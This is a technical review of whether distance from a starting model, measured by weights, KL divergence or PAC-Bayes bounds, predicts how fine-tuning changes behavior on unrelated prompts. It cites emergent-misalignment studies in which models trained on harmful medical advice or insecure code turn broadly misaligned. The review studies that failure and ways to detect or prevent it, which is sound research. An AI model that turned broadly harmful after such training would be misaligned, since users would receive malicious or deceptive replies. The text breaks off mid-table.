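# Does Distance from the Starting Model Predict How Fine-Tuning Changes Behavior Outside the Training Domain?

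## The question and the quantities being compared

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a new, usually much smaller dataset. A company that fine-tunes a general chat model on its own support conversations to make it better at support can also change how it behaves on everything else. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on 5,400 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. They then gave it 24 open-ended prompts unrelated to medicine, including ones about boredom, quick money and what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model rated 19.75% of the replies misaligned, compared with 0.08% before fine-tuning.

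Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, also found it in a smaller Qwen model. After they trained the model on harmful medical advice, 26.8% of its replies to 168 unrelated prompts were misaligned.

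Anyone who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can measure how far its weights or outputs have moved. Could that distance have warned of the harmful replies before anybody thought of the right 24 questions to ask? A single number that gave such a warning would be useful because harm may appear on prompts nobody tests. But every fine-tuning run moves the model, including harmless ones. Kaczér and colleagues also trained on sound answers to medical questions, and the misaligned rate on unrelated prompts was 0.00%. A useful distance would have to distinguish that run from the one that produced the harmful replies.

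Some evidence suggests that distance alone is not enough to predict how behavior changes outside the training domain. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares models trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports with models trained on benign answers to the same prompts. By the paper's measure of drift, the benign Llama model moved 72% as far as the dangerous one, but its predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. For the Qwen models, the figures were 65% and 39%.

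### Models, prompts and behavioral change

In this report, the starting model is the aligned model before the fine-tuning in question (often called the base or reference model in papers), and the fine-tuned model is the model afterwards. A language model turns a prompt into a probability distribution over replies, and its weights, which are billions of numbers, determine that distribution. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the probability of the replies in the new dataset or, in reinforcement learning, of replies that earn a high reward.

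Many of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the starting weights and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scale and B and A are thin matrices whose product has rank at most r. The experimenter chooses r, and Kaczér and colleagues set it to 32. Removing the addition restores the starting model exactly, which makes the two models easy to compare.

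P is the distribution of training prompts (medical questions in the case above), and Q is a distribution of off-domain prompts, meaning prompts of a kind that the fine-tuning data does not represent. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Which prompts are off-domain depends on the fine-tuning dataset. A request for malware is off-domain for the medical model but in-domain for a model that learned to write insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts 3,202 test items into 15 subject areas and, for each fine-tuned model, drops the items that match its training data before computing any rate.

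The thing to bound or predict is a difference in behavior on Q. Let h(x, y) be a judge's label for reply y to prompt x, a number between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning that the behavior in question occurred. Then

behavioral change = | E[h] under the fine-tuned model − E[h] under the starting model |

where each expectation E averages over prompts from Q and over the replies the model gives to them. In the medical case h is 1 when the judge scores a reply below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and the behavioral change is 19.67 percentage points.

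In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) define their unsafe rate as an expectation of this form and point out that it depends on the judge, the prompts, the inference mode and the decoding settings. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised the unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8% without changing the weights. A fair comparison of two models therefore has to hold everything except the weights fixed.

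The choice of h matters too. Domingues and colleagues scored 104 fine-tuned models on eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, and also on the eight questions that most papers on emergent misalignment use. They divided each rise in a behavior by the largest rise possible from its starting rate, so a rise from 50% to 75% counts as 0.5. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. A distance could therefore quite possibly track one h closely and another hardly at all.

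### Three kinds of distance

Weight distance is a norm of the difference between the fine-tuned and starting weights, such as the square root of the sum of squared differences. Function-space distance is the average difference between the two models' outputs over a stated distribution of inputs. KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and for language models researchers average it over prompts. Unlike weight distance, the other two measures depend on the prompts used, so each has separate values on P and Q. A developer can usually get only the value on P.

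For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes y,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

with the sum running over all outcomes. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats. KL is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit.

Suppose a prompt allows only two replies, one harmful and one harmless. The starting model gives the harmful reply with probability 0.01 and the fine-tuned model gives it with probability 0.20. The forward KL, which is KL(starting, fine-tuned), comes to

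0.01 ln(0.01/0.20) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.80) = −0.030 + 0.211 = 0.181 nats.

The reverse KL, which is KL(fine-tuned, starting), comes to

0.20 ln(0.20/0.01) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.99) = 0.599 − 0.170 = 0.429 nats.

Other starting rates pull the two further apart:

| Harmful rate, starting model | Harmful rate, fine-tuned model | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.181 | 0.429 |
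| 0.01% | 20% | 0.222 | 1.342 |
| 0% | 20% | 0.223 | infinite |
| 20% | 1% | 0.429 | 0.181 |

The behavioral change is 19 or 20 points in every row. Forward KL weights each reply by the starting model's probability, so a reply that the starting model almost never gave adds almost nothing to the sum, however common it has become. Reverse KL weights each reply by the fine-tuned model's probability, so it is large when a reply that used to be very rare becomes common. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) recommends penalizing reverse KL in reinforcement learning for this reason, because the penalty keeps outcomes that are very unlikely under the starting model very unlikely. But *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forward KL was slightly better at predicting forgetting. A figure for "the KL to the base model" is therefore hard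 to interpret unless its direction is given.

### Bound, predictor, intervention

The claim that distance from the starting model "controls" behavior can mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. It can mean that distance gives a bound, which is a theorem that behavioral change cannot exceed some function of the distance under stated assumptions. The bound applies to every run that meets those assumptions, including runs nobody has tried. The claim can also mean that distance is a predictor, so that across a set of fine-tuning runs, those that moved further also changed more. Or it can mean that distance is a target for intervention, so that a developer can prevent the change by keeping the distance small during training.

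A bound on behavior change can be correct without helping to predict the change. Suppose a theorem limits the change to 60 percentage points at a given distance, and real runs at that distance change by 0 to 20 points. The theorem doesn't help distinguish the runs that change a lot from those that barely change.

One quantity often predicts another without bounding it. Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL on the new task, and a single curve accounted for 96% of the variance in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. They don't prove that forgetting must follow such a curve, and they say the mechanism is still unknown. With other models and tasks, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and lost performance, so a linear fit would leave nearly three quarters of the variance unexplained. An observed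 relationship may weaken like this whenever the setup changes, whereas a bound holds as long as its assumptions do.

Whether limiting a distance during fine-tuning prevents behavior changes has to be tested separately from whether that distance predicts them. Kaczér and colleagues repeated the bad-medical-advice run with a penalty on KL from the starting model, computed on the training data, and the misaligned rate on unrelated questions fell from 19.75% to 1.58%. When they instead penalized the distance between the two models' internal activations, the rate was essentially unchanged at 20.21%. Other penalty strengths might give different results.

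However, the KL penalty can keep a model from learning its intended task. On synthetic algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning brought the model to between 30% and 38% correct, but with the penalty it stayed at 1% or below. The penalty did not cause this problem on a question-answering task in Faroese, so it is unclear how often it would in practice. The penalty's success also does not show that KL would have ranked unpenalized runs correctly. The penalty may work partly by limiting learning in general, since it also reduced harmful answers to medical questions, from 51.73% to 35.77%.

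Mukherjee and colleagues give an example of the opposite mismatch, where prediction is good but a natural intervention has little effect. Their predictor is the rate of the trained behavior inside the training domain. After the rates are rescaled, it tracks the rate in other domains nearly linearly, with R² of at least 0.9 in all 14 pooled fits. They tried to reduce the slope by restraining the weight update in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay (a pull on the trained weights toward zero) moved the slope for unsafe behavior by at most 0.13. Weight decay reduced the spread to other domains mainly by making the model learn less.

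### Held-out error, forgetting and safety

Papers also differ in which outcome they measure, and "generalization" often refers to any of three. The oldest is error on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, which is the subject of most learning theory. For the medical dataset, low held-out error means giving bad medical advice on new questions as well. The medical model did well by that standard, since its rate of misaligned answers on new questions from the same dataset rose from 0.23% to 51.73%.

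Forgetting is a drop in performance on earlier tasks after training on a new one. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, separately from success on the new task. A model can keep those abilities and still become harmful. Domingues and colleagues averaged their results over thirteen datasets that induce emergent misalignment. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model gained 1.3 points on capability tests and the 4-billion-parameter version lost 5.9, yet their overall shifts toward misaligned behavior were almost the same, at 0.220 and 0.217. So even if a distance predicts forgetting well, we can't yet assume that it predicts harm.

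The remaining outcome, change in safety behavior, also covers several distinct behaviors. Betley and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent questions. The other models complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. Researchers could therefore reach opposite but correct conclusions about the same fine-tuned model, depending on whether they counted refusals or malicious answers.

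### Closeness to a flawed model

Behavioral change is an absolute difference, so a fine-tuned model that behaves like its starting model keeps that model's bad behavior as well as its good behavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It scored 7% misaligned before they fine-tuned it, and would still score 7% after fine-tuning if behavioral change were zero.

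Large changes in behavior can also be improvements. Latif and colleagues tracked OLMo 3, an open model with published training stages. On a benchmark of harmful requests, its unsafe rate fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.9% after instruction training, an improvement of 35.1 percentage points. Any bound on the absolute difference that rules out a harm of that size would also rule out this improvement.

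Cohen and colleagues consider a trusted policy, a person or system that can be relied on never to do some particular bad thing. The starting model is typically an imperfect imitation of such a policy. Suppose the trusted policy never takes a certain action and the starting model takes it 0.5% of the time. KL(trusted, starting) is then only 0.005 nats. If the fine-tuned model is identical to the starting model, KL(fine-tuned, starting) is zero, but KL(fine-tuned, trusted) is infinite because the fine-tuned model sometimes takes an action the trusted policy never takes. This can happen because KL does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is never greater than the total distance through a third. A safety argument based on a small KL therefore also needs the starting model's rate of bad behavior on Q. Measuring that rate requires tests on Q, but one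 set of tests can be used for every later fine-tune of the same model.

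## PAC-Bayes bounds centered on the starting model

PAC-Bayes bounds are among the best-known theorems that explicitly include the distance between a fine-tuned model and its starting model. They limit the generalization gap, which is a model's average loss on new examples minus its average loss on its training examples. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the limit holds with a stated probability and allows a stated error. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions over models, one fixed before training and one chosen afterwards.

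### McAllester's theorem

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) starts from a much simpler case, where a single model is fixed before n independent examples are drawn and its loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, with probability at least 1 − δ the model's expected loss on a new example exceeds its average loss on the sample by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.012.

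This argument doesn't hold for a trained model, because training picks a model that does well on those particular examples. If training picks from a list of M models written down in advance, the inequality still holds with ln(M/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). Choosing among a billion models only raises the limit from 0.012 to 0.034. But a network's weights can take infinitely many values, so no finite list covers them. PAC-Bayes bounds handle this case by replacing ln M with a KL divergence between two distributions over weights.

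The prior, π, is a distribution over weights that must be fixed before anyone sees the training sample. The posterior, ρ, can depend on the sample in any way at all, and it need not come from Bayes' rule. (Papers usually write P and Q for these, but here P and Q are the prompt distributions.) Let L(w) be the expected loss of weights w on new examples and L̂(w) their average loss on the n training examples. David McAllester proved the original theorem in 1999. In the form that *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) uses, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every posterior ρ satisfies

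E[L(w)] ≤ E[L̂(w)] + √( (KL(ρ, π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

where both expectations average over weights w drawn from ρ. The square root is the limit on the gap. A KL of 200 nats costs roughly as much as picking one model from a list of e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷.

This KL compares distributions over weights, whereas the KL in most fine-tuning papers compares distributions over replies, and the two can differ greatly. If fine-tuning changes only weights that have no effect on any output, the KL over replies is zero, but the KL over weights still grows with the size of the change. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the PAC-Bayes KL as measuring deviation from pretrained behavior, which is only loosely true because the term compares distributions over models without measuring what any model does on a given prompt.

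### Why the starting weights can serve as the prior

Suppose a network memorizes 10,000 examples whose yes-or-no labels came from coin flips. It makes no mistakes on them and gets half of all new examples wrong. If the theorem let us center the prior on this network after training it, we could choose a posterior identical to the prior, and the KL would be zero. The formula would then bound the gap between training and test error at 0.02, although the actual gap is 0.5. The theorem doesn't allow this because its probability of 1 − δ is over repeated draws of the sample with the prior π held fixed.

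The starting model's weights are set before the fine-tuning sample is drawn, so a prior centered on them is normally valid. *Bilevel Optimization* calls it the natural prior for a language model, and *LENSLLM* (2025) uses the same approach in its bound for transformers, with noise around the pretrained weights as the prior and noise around the fine-tuned weights as the posterior. However, the starting model must not already have been trained on the fine-tuning examples, which may be hard to check if its training data included much of the web. The amount of noise must not depend on the sample either, unless the proof accounts for that choice. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that a developer can also build the prior from some of the data if the bound accounts for this, for instance by using separate data for the loss.

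### How weight distance enters

Let w₀ be the starting weights and w₁ the fine-tuned weights. Take the prior to be a Gaussian centered on w₀ and the posterior a Gaussian centered on w₁, both with independent noise of variance σ² on every weight. A draw from the posterior is w = w₁ + u, where u is the noise. The normalizing constants of the two Gaussians cancel, so

ln( ρ(w)/π(w) ) = ( ‖w − w₀‖² − ‖w − w₁‖² ) / 2σ² = ( ‖w₁ − w₀‖² + 2u·(w₁ − w₀) ) / 2σ²

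The noise has mean zero, so the term containing u vanishes on average and leaves

KL(ρ, π) = ‖w₁ − w₀‖² / 2σ²

The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is the squared weight distance divided by twice the noise variance. Swapping the Gaussians gives the same value, so the direction of the KL doesn't matter here, although it mattered a lot for replies.

With 10,000 examples, noise of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the limits are as follows.

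| Weight distance | KL over weights (nats) | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 1.00 |

At distance 1, the theorem guarantees that a model with 5% error on its training examples has at most about 15% error on new ones. At distance 10, its bound on the gap between the two errors is above 1. Such a bound is called vacuous because it guarantees nothing, since a loss between 0 and 1 can never produce a gap that large.

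More noise shrinks the KL, and with σ = 0.5 the limit at distance 10 falls back to 0.10. But the theorem uses the noisy model's training loss, which rises when there is too much noise. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, measured this on a ResNet-18 image classifier fine-tuned to recognize bird species. Its average training loss was 0.61 with noise of 0.0001, 0.62 with noise of 0.001 and 1.45 with noise of 0.01. At 0.001, which barely raised the loss, the limit at distance 1 with the same 10,000 examples is 5.0, which is vacuous. Even at 0.01, where the loss has more than doubled, the limit is 0.50. The limit of 0.10 therefore depends on a noise level too high for this classifier.

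Removing the noise does not help, because a posterior concentrated on a single point generally has infinite KL from a continuous prior, as *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) points out. The paper also notes that the KL the bound allows grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the allowed distance grows with the square root of that number. It uses this to explain why fine-tuning on small financial datasets hardly improves on the pretrained model. This explanation reads too much into an upper limit, because a model that moves further than the bound allows loses its guarantee but may still generalize well.

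### From vacuous to nonvacuous bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds for real networks were usually far above 1 until 2017, when Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first nonvacuous one for a deep network. They searched directly for a posterior that made the bound small, instead of training normally and computing the bound afterwards. Later researchers tightened the bounds on the small image benchmarks MNIST and CIFAR, mostly by using part of the training data to get a better prior.

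Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, observe that these tighter guarantees are usually close to what one would get by training on the first part of the data and using the rest as an ordinary test set. The posterior in such experiments hardly moves from the prior, so the theorem has little learning left to explain. They also prove that, for a wide class of PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable guarantee depends only on how training loss is distributed under the prior. A good guarantee therefore requires a prior that already gives enough probability to models that do well.

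One example has 500 training examples and two classifiers, one perfect and one wrong half the time. A prior split evenly between them has an average error of 25% and gives a guaranteed error of at most 6.2%. A prior entirely on a single classifier with 10% error has a lower average error but gives a weaker guarantee of 15.5%. Giving some probability to an excellent model therefore improves the guarantee more than having a low average error does.

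For fine-tuning, the best possible bound therefore depends on how often a noisy copy of the starting model does well on the new task. An aligned model almost never gives harmful medical advice, so few noisy copies of it will fit a dataset of such advice. This makes a good bound for that dataset hard to get, but only because the task is unfamiliar. An equally unfamiliar harmless task, such as using an invented notation, would have the same problem.

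Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that a useful measure of a network's capacity has to depend on distance from its initialization, because training explores only a region around that point. But in 2019 they also constructed examples in which training reliably finds models with very low test error, yet uniform convergence gives a nearly vacuous bound. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training and test error for every model that training might produce, all at once. In these examples, no bound of this kind can be useful, however it measures distance.

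A loose bound can still contain a quantity that ranks models well. Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested this in 2020 by comparing many proposed complexity measures with how well trained networks generalized. Li and Zhang, who chose their method partly on this evidence, report that PAC-Bayes measures correlated better with real performance than the alternatives.

Researchers have obtained nonvacuous bounds for language models mainly by compressing the models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces this work, much of it by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues. By compressing an image model called MobileViT, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 40.9% on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes. In 2024 they reached nonvacuous bounds for LLaMA 2, but for versions that store each weight in two bits, so that a weight has only four possible values. Compression helps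 because there are far fewer compressed models to choose between, but the guarantee then covers the compressed model and not the one that most developers would deploy. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* notes that standard PAC-Bayes bounds on the weights of language models are often vacuous, and instead bounds the error of an optimized prompt.

### Bounds written for fine-tuning

Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, derived a distance bound by a different route. They used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. Let Dⱼ be the furthest that layer j may move from its pretrained weights and Bⱼ a limit on the size of that layer's weight matrix. Leaving out constants and a small confidence term, their limit on the gap is

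( Σⱼ Dⱼ/Bⱼ ) × ( Πⱼ 2Bⱼ ) / √n

They measure both quantities by the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix. A second version uses Euclidean distance and has extra factors that grow with layer width.

The sum over layers can be small after gentle fine-tuning, but the product over layers can still make the bound very large. The product comes from the worst case, in which each layer amplifies a change as much as its weights permit. If each of 50 layers doubles a disturbance, it is about 10¹⁵ times larger at the output.

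Gouk and colleagues still got good practical results by fine-tuning two image models, ResNet-101 and EfficientNetB0, while forcing every layer to stay within a set distance of its pretrained weights. On a dataset of aircraft types, ResNet-101 reached 72.0% test accuracy with this limit, compared with 51.8% without it. A hard limit worked better on average than a penalty on the same distance. A very tight limit stopped the model from learning, while a very loose one let it overfit, though this reduced accuracy only slightly.

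They computed the bound for a small MNIST network trained from random weights and found it too loose to use for choosing between models or guaranteeing test performance. They did not compute it for the fine-tuned models.

Li and Zhang's Theorem 4.1 is a true PAC-Bayes bound, built on the Gaussian prior and posterior above. It covers the fine-tuned network itself and not a noisy version of it. To achieve this, they choose noise so small that it changes the loss by no more than a chosen amount ε, and they add ε to the bound. In simplified form the limit on the gap is

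ε + (constant/ε) × √( H ln(LH) × S² × Σᵢ Dᵢ² / n ), where S = Σᵢ Πⱼ≠ᵢ (Bⱼ + Dⱼ)

Here L is the number of layers, H is the largest layer width, and each term of S is the product of the sizes of all layers except one. The product over layers appears again, this time as a result of removing the noise. A disturbance in one layer passes through all the others, so in a deep network its effect is guaranteed to be small only if the noise is tiny, which makes the KL huge.

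When Li and Zhang fine-tuned ResNet-18 on seven image datasets, the weights stayed close to their pretrained values, and the top layers moved much further than the bottom ones. They therefore limited how far each layer could move, with tighter limits at the bottom than at the top. Tightening the limits reduced the difference between training and test accuracy on a dataset of indoor scenes, including when they mislabeled many of the training images on purpose. This shows that restricting distance can reduce that difference, but not that the theorem's bound is close to it.

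Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, replaced the product over layers with the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, so it shows how steeply the loss curves in each direction. (The Fisher information matrix plays a similar role for a model's outputs.) Let vᵢ be the change in layer i's weights, written as one long vector, and let Hᵢ⁺ be the Hessian for that layer with its negative curvatures set to zero. With C as the largest possible loss, their limit on the gap is roughly

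√C × Σᵢ √( max vᵢᵀ Hᵢ⁺ vᵢ ) / √n

where the maximum runs over examples, and a smaller error term is left out.

Two changes of equal length can now have very different values of vᵀHv. In a layer with two weights, where the curvature is 0.01 along one and 4 along the other, a change of (3, 0.1) gives vᵀHv = 0.13, while a change of (0.1, 3) gives 36. The square root of the second value is about 17 times that of the first.

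Ju and colleagues then computed several bounds on the same fine-tuned ResNet-50 image models.

| Bound | What multiplies the distance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gouk and colleagues | Product of layer sizes | 2.04 × 10⁶⁹ | 2.72 × 10⁶⁹ |
| Li and Zhang | Product of layer sizes | 1.63 × 10²⁷ | 1.31 × 10²⁹ |
| Ju and colleagues | Curvature of the loss | 2.26 | 7.23 |

For BERT-Base, a small language model, the curvature bound was 3.83 on a task of recognizing paraphrases and 9.71 on a task of judging sentiment. These are very large improvements, but the bounds are still high. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, and guessing between two gives 0.69. With a gap of 2.26, a model with almost no training loss on CIFAR-10 could do nearly as badly as guessing on new images. The bounds for the other three datasets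 are well above the loss from guessing.

The curvature measure is a better predictor. Ju and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on two image datasets and BERT-Base on the paraphrase task, using methods such as early stopping, weight decay and explicit limits on distance. In their plots, models with a larger curvature measure also had a larger measured gap. They also varied the distance limit for a vision transformer from 0.1 to 1.0 and compared the measured gap with the curvature measure and an older distance bound, which they had to divide by 10⁷⁴ to fit on the same plot.

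There are some reasons for caution about this result. The measure uses the maximum curvature over training and test examples together, so nobody could compute it as defined before having test data. The proof also chooses a noise distribution using a formula that contains v, the change made by fine-tuning, and then treats that distribution as fixed. It is not obvious how this fits with the requirement that the prior be independent of the sample. The theorem also requires activation functions with smooth derivatives, but a standard ResNet uses ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

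A more recent experiment suggests that, even on the training distribution, the generalization gap depends on the starting model as well as the fine-tuning distance. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, started with an image network whose weights they had set by hand to carry out a known algorithm for analyzing textures. They prove a PAC-Bayes bound on the gap that is proportional to the fine-tuning distance divided by the square root of the number of training examples, provided the network is stable under small weight changes. Across four image datasets, runs that ended closer to the starting weights tended to have smaller gaps. But networks with random starting weights had larger gaps than this trend would predict from the distance they moved.

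Zhang and colleagues use their bound as a reason to keep the distance small during training. They don't use it to certify the trained model's performance, since anyone can test that on held-out data. That seems like the right use for most of these theorems.

### Why a small gap does not limit behavior elsewhere

All of this work concerns the gap between training loss and loss on new examples of the same kind. Applying the theorem to behavioral change on off-domain prompts would require extending each of its premises.

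The basic theorem covers a randomized predictor, meaning a model that draws fresh noise for its weights, whereas a developer deploys one fixed set of weights. Li and Zhang prove a bound that applies to fixed weights, but its value on a real network is near 10²⁷.

The loss is also usually the wrong quantity, because it measures disagreement with the answers in the fine-tuning dataset even when those answers are harmful. The theorem accepts any loss between 0 and 1, so a developer could instead use the judge's label h as the loss and measure how often the model's replies to the training prompts are harmful. With the 5,400 examples in that dataset, noise of 0.05 and a weight distance of 1, the theorem would then guarantee that the noisy model's harmful rate on new medical questions is at most 14 percentage points above its rate on the training questions. The guarantee would still apply only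 to medical questions.

The most important premise is the restriction to medical questions. Alquier defines the expected loss over the same distribution that produced the training sample, and the proof depends on this from its first step, where Hoeffding's inequality compares a sample average with its expected value. *The Geometry of Robustness* extends its bound to shifted and adversarial images by applying the theorem to each kind of data and combining the results. This requires measuring the loss on a sample of each kind, but a developer who has a sample of the off-domain prompts can test the model on them directly. Domain-adaptation bounds are designed to work without labels from the new distribution, but they need an additional term for how much the two distributions differ.

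A model trained on bad medical advice could give bad advice on every training question and every new medical question. Its loss would be equally low on both, so its gap would be zero, which satisfies the theorem. A model that learned sound medical advice equally well would also have a gap of zero. In the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, however, only the training on bad advice led to misaligned replies on unrelated prompts, such as those about boredom or ruling the world. The theorem can't be used to distinguish these cases because its inputs are the training loss, the distance, the noise, the number of examples and the confidence level, none of which involves unrelated prompts.

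The gap also doesn't measure behavioral change, even within the training domain. It compares one model's performance on two sets of examples, whereas measuring behavioral change requires comparing two models on the same prompts. The medical model's sharp rise in harmful answers to new medical questions is compatible with a gap of zero. The theorem includes distance to account for the weights being chosen after looking at the data, so a short distance gives some protection against overfitting. Emergent misalignment is a different problem, because a model can learn its dataset without overfitting and still behave badly elsewhere.

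One step in Li and Zhang's proof does apply outside the training domain. To remove the noise, they prove that a small change in the weights can change the network's output by only a limited amount, for every input up to a certain size, whether or not it resembles the training data. The same reasoning works when the change comes from fine-tuning, so it limits how far outputs can move on off-domain prompts, at least for the simple feed-forward networks they study. But this step also introduces the product over layers, which makes the limit far too large to rule anything out in a deep network.

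## Distance between weights

PAC-Bayes theory does not settle how much a model's behavior on Q can change when its weights move a given distance. That amount depends heavily on how one measures the distance.

### Norms of the weight change

The Euclidean distance between the starting and fine-tuned models is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. Per-layer Frobenius distance is the same calculation for one weight matrix at a time, so it shows which layers changed. Researchers often divide this distance by the Frobenius norm of the layer's starting weights to get a relative change.

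Spectral distance is the length of the longest output that the change in a matrix can produce from an input of length 1. Suppose one change to a 100-by-100 matrix adds 1 to a single diagonal entry, and another adds 0.1 to all 100 diagonal entries. Both have a Frobenius norm of 1, but their spectral norms are 1 and 0.1. The stable rank is the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm, which is 1 for the concentrated change and 100 for the spread-out one.

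Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with two methods. One was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients. The other was evolution strategies, a method without gradients that repeatedly makes noisy copies of the model, scores them, and moves the weights toward the noise in the copies that did well. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, GRPO raised accuracy from 20.5% to 74.5%, and evolution strategies raised it to 75.1%. The Euclidean distance from the starting model was 1.00 for GRPO and 87.28 for evolution strategies.

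The gap is smaller in spectral norm. The average stable rank was 60 for GRPO and 1,100 for evolution strategies, so if all the matrices were alike, the evolution strategies model moved about 20 times as far as the GRPO model in that norm, instead of 87 times.

Almost all of the larger distance is noise. Hoy and colleagues show that a random walk by this method would have a squared distance of α²dT/N, where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights, T the number of updates and N the number of noisy copies. With their settings (α = 0.00075, d ≈ 4 billion, N = 30), the formula gives distances of 87, 122, 150 and 173 after 100, 200, 300 and 400 updates. They measured 87.28, 122.76, 149.99 and 173.00, so scoring the copies at random would have moved the model about as far without teaching it anything.

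The noise may still do some damage. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that evolution strategies moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did, and that performance on an earlier task fell by roughly 10%. Hoy and colleagues had mixed results after training on four tasks. On a test of general knowledge, the model trained with evolution strategies had lost 3.7 points and the GRPO model had gained 0.8. On instruction following, the evolution strategies model had gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model had lost 1.3.

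### Fisher-weighted distance and KL divergence

Euclidean distance treats two weight changes of the same size as equal, even if one affects every reply and the other affects none. Fisher-weighted distance scales each direction of change by how much it alters the model's output distribution on given prompts.

For a prompt x and a reply y, let s(y) be the gradient of ln p(y|x) with respect to the weights, taken at the starting model. The Fisher information matrix F is the average of s(y)s(y)ᵀ over the chosen prompts and over replies drawn from the starting model. If v is the change in weights from fine-tuning, the Fisher-weighted distance is √(vᵀFv). The change in a reply's log-probability is approximately v·s(y), so vᵀFv, which is the average of (v·s(y))², is approximately the mean squared change.

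This distance is closely related to KL divergence. Write p for the starting model's probabilities, p′ for the fine-tuned model's, and H(y) for the matrix of second derivatives of ln p(y|x). For a small change v,

ln p′(y) ≈ ln p(y) + v·s(y) + ½ vᵀH(y)v

The forward KL is the average of ln p(y) − ln p′(y) over replies from the starting model, so

KL(starting, fine-tuned) ≈ −v·E[s] − ½ vᵀE[H]v

The probabilities of all replies sum to 1 whatever the weights are. Differentiating that sum once shows that E[s] = 0, and differentiating it twice shows that E[H] = −F. This leaves

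KL(starting, fine-tuned) ≈ ½ vᵀFv

The reverse KL has the same approximation, so the difference between the two directions appears only in the terms left out.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this expansion to analyze how fine-tuning damages safety. The expansion requires that log-probabilities vary smoothly with the weights and that v be small, because the remaining error grows with the cube of v's length. The paper also assumes that the starting model already gives exactly the intended distribution of replies, so that KL can be treated as a loss of alignment. The expansion doesn't need this assumption.

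How small v has to be depends on the behavior. For example, a model with one weight w might give a harmful reply with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), starting at p = 0.01. Its Fisher matrix at that starting point is a single number, p(1 − p) = 0.0099.

| Harmful rate after the change | Change in w | ½ vᵀFv (nats) | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 0.096 | 0.000046 | 0.000047 | 0.000049 |
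| 2% | 0.70 | 0.0024 | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |
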